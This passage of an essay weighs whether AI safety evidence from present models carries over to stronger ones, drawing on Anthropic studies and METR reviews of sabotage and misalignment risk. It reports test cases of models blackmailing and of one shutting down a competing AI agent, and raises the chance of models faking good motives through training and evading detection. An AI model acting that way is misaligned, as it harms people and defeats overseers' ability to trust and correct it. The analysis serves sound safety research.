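Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, criticizes an example of such an argument. A group of Anthropic researchers asked whether AI systems fail in a consistent direction, as a system with a wrong goal might, or at random. They used a standard formula from statistics:

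average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have an average squared error of 9, but only the first makes the same error every time. The researchers found that failures become more scattered as tasks get harder, and predicted that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal.

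Kinne accepts the measurements but not the prediction. The formula needs a known right answer, and many of the situations that worry people don't have one. Also, tasks that are hard for today's models may be easy for stronger ones, so we can't use a trend from easy tasks to hard ones to predict what will happen as the models themselves improve.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, was more careful when it reviewed Anthropic's claim in October 2026 that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR's verdict as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling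 out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Suppose someone argues that since today's AI is low-risk, much stronger AI will be too. The argument meets Bartha's first condition, because METR identifies what mainly keeps the risk low today, which is that the models can't do enough. But the second condition requires that the target not be known to lack this limitation, and a much stronger AI lacks it by definition. That difference is critical, so the argument fails. Similarly, if Cotra's lion cub is harmless only because it is small, we can't infer anything about the adult from its harmlessness. It doesn't follow that stronger AI will be dangerous, since a retriever puppy is also harmless partly because it is small, and it usually grows into a gentle dog.

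A different argument is that the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* will keep working on stronger models. The connection in the source case is fairly clear, because the misbehavior returned when the researchers removed parts of the training. But they say they don't fully understand why the methods work, so they can't list everything the success depends on. It may depend on having judges who can recognize a good answer, or on models that can't fake good motives throughout training. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about much larger models and allow that the methods may become less effective. Nobody knows of a critical difference yet, so the conclusion is plausible in Bartha's sense. That doesn't make it highly probable, since an argument passes this test most easily when people know little about the target.

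The same judgment applies to the corresponding pessimistic argument, that stronger models will misbehave because present ones do. If the blackmail came from a gap in the training, the argument depends on whether future developers leave similar gaps. They may, especially in situations they haven't thought of, but we can't infer how often from the blackmail results.

Present models are better stand-ins for future AI than dumb holes are for black holes, because future systems may well use the same kinds of network and training. In this respect, present models resemble the iron samples used to study the earth's core. But researchers could reproduce the core's pressure on the iron, whereas AI researchers can't reproduce the capability of a system that nobody has built.

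Comparing more similar cases can reduce the problem. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a report in which Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low. Anthropic applied this judgment to future models only within a stated scope. Stating the scope is good practice because it commits the writer in advance to when the analogy stops applying. Such limits proved sensible. The Japanese technology news site ITmedia reported that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, and that one reason was that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5, shut down a competing AI agent in a deliberately extreme test.

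Short steps still add up if nobody checks them. If good behavior had a 95 percent chance of surviving each new generation of models, it would have only a 60 percent chance of surviving ten:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If developers test every generation, they can correct the failures they find before taking the next step. The remaining danger is a failure that the tests miss, or one that comes when the AI is already too powerful for anyone to correct. Developers also have less time for each check. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

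*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". This is consistent with its title if the hard part is the step to much stronger systems. Evolution is relevant to that step because human abilities eventually outgrew the conditions that had shaped human motives, which has not happened with present models. This one case can't show how likely the same outcome is for AI, but it suggests measuring whether each new model still behaves well in the situations that its new abilities make possible.
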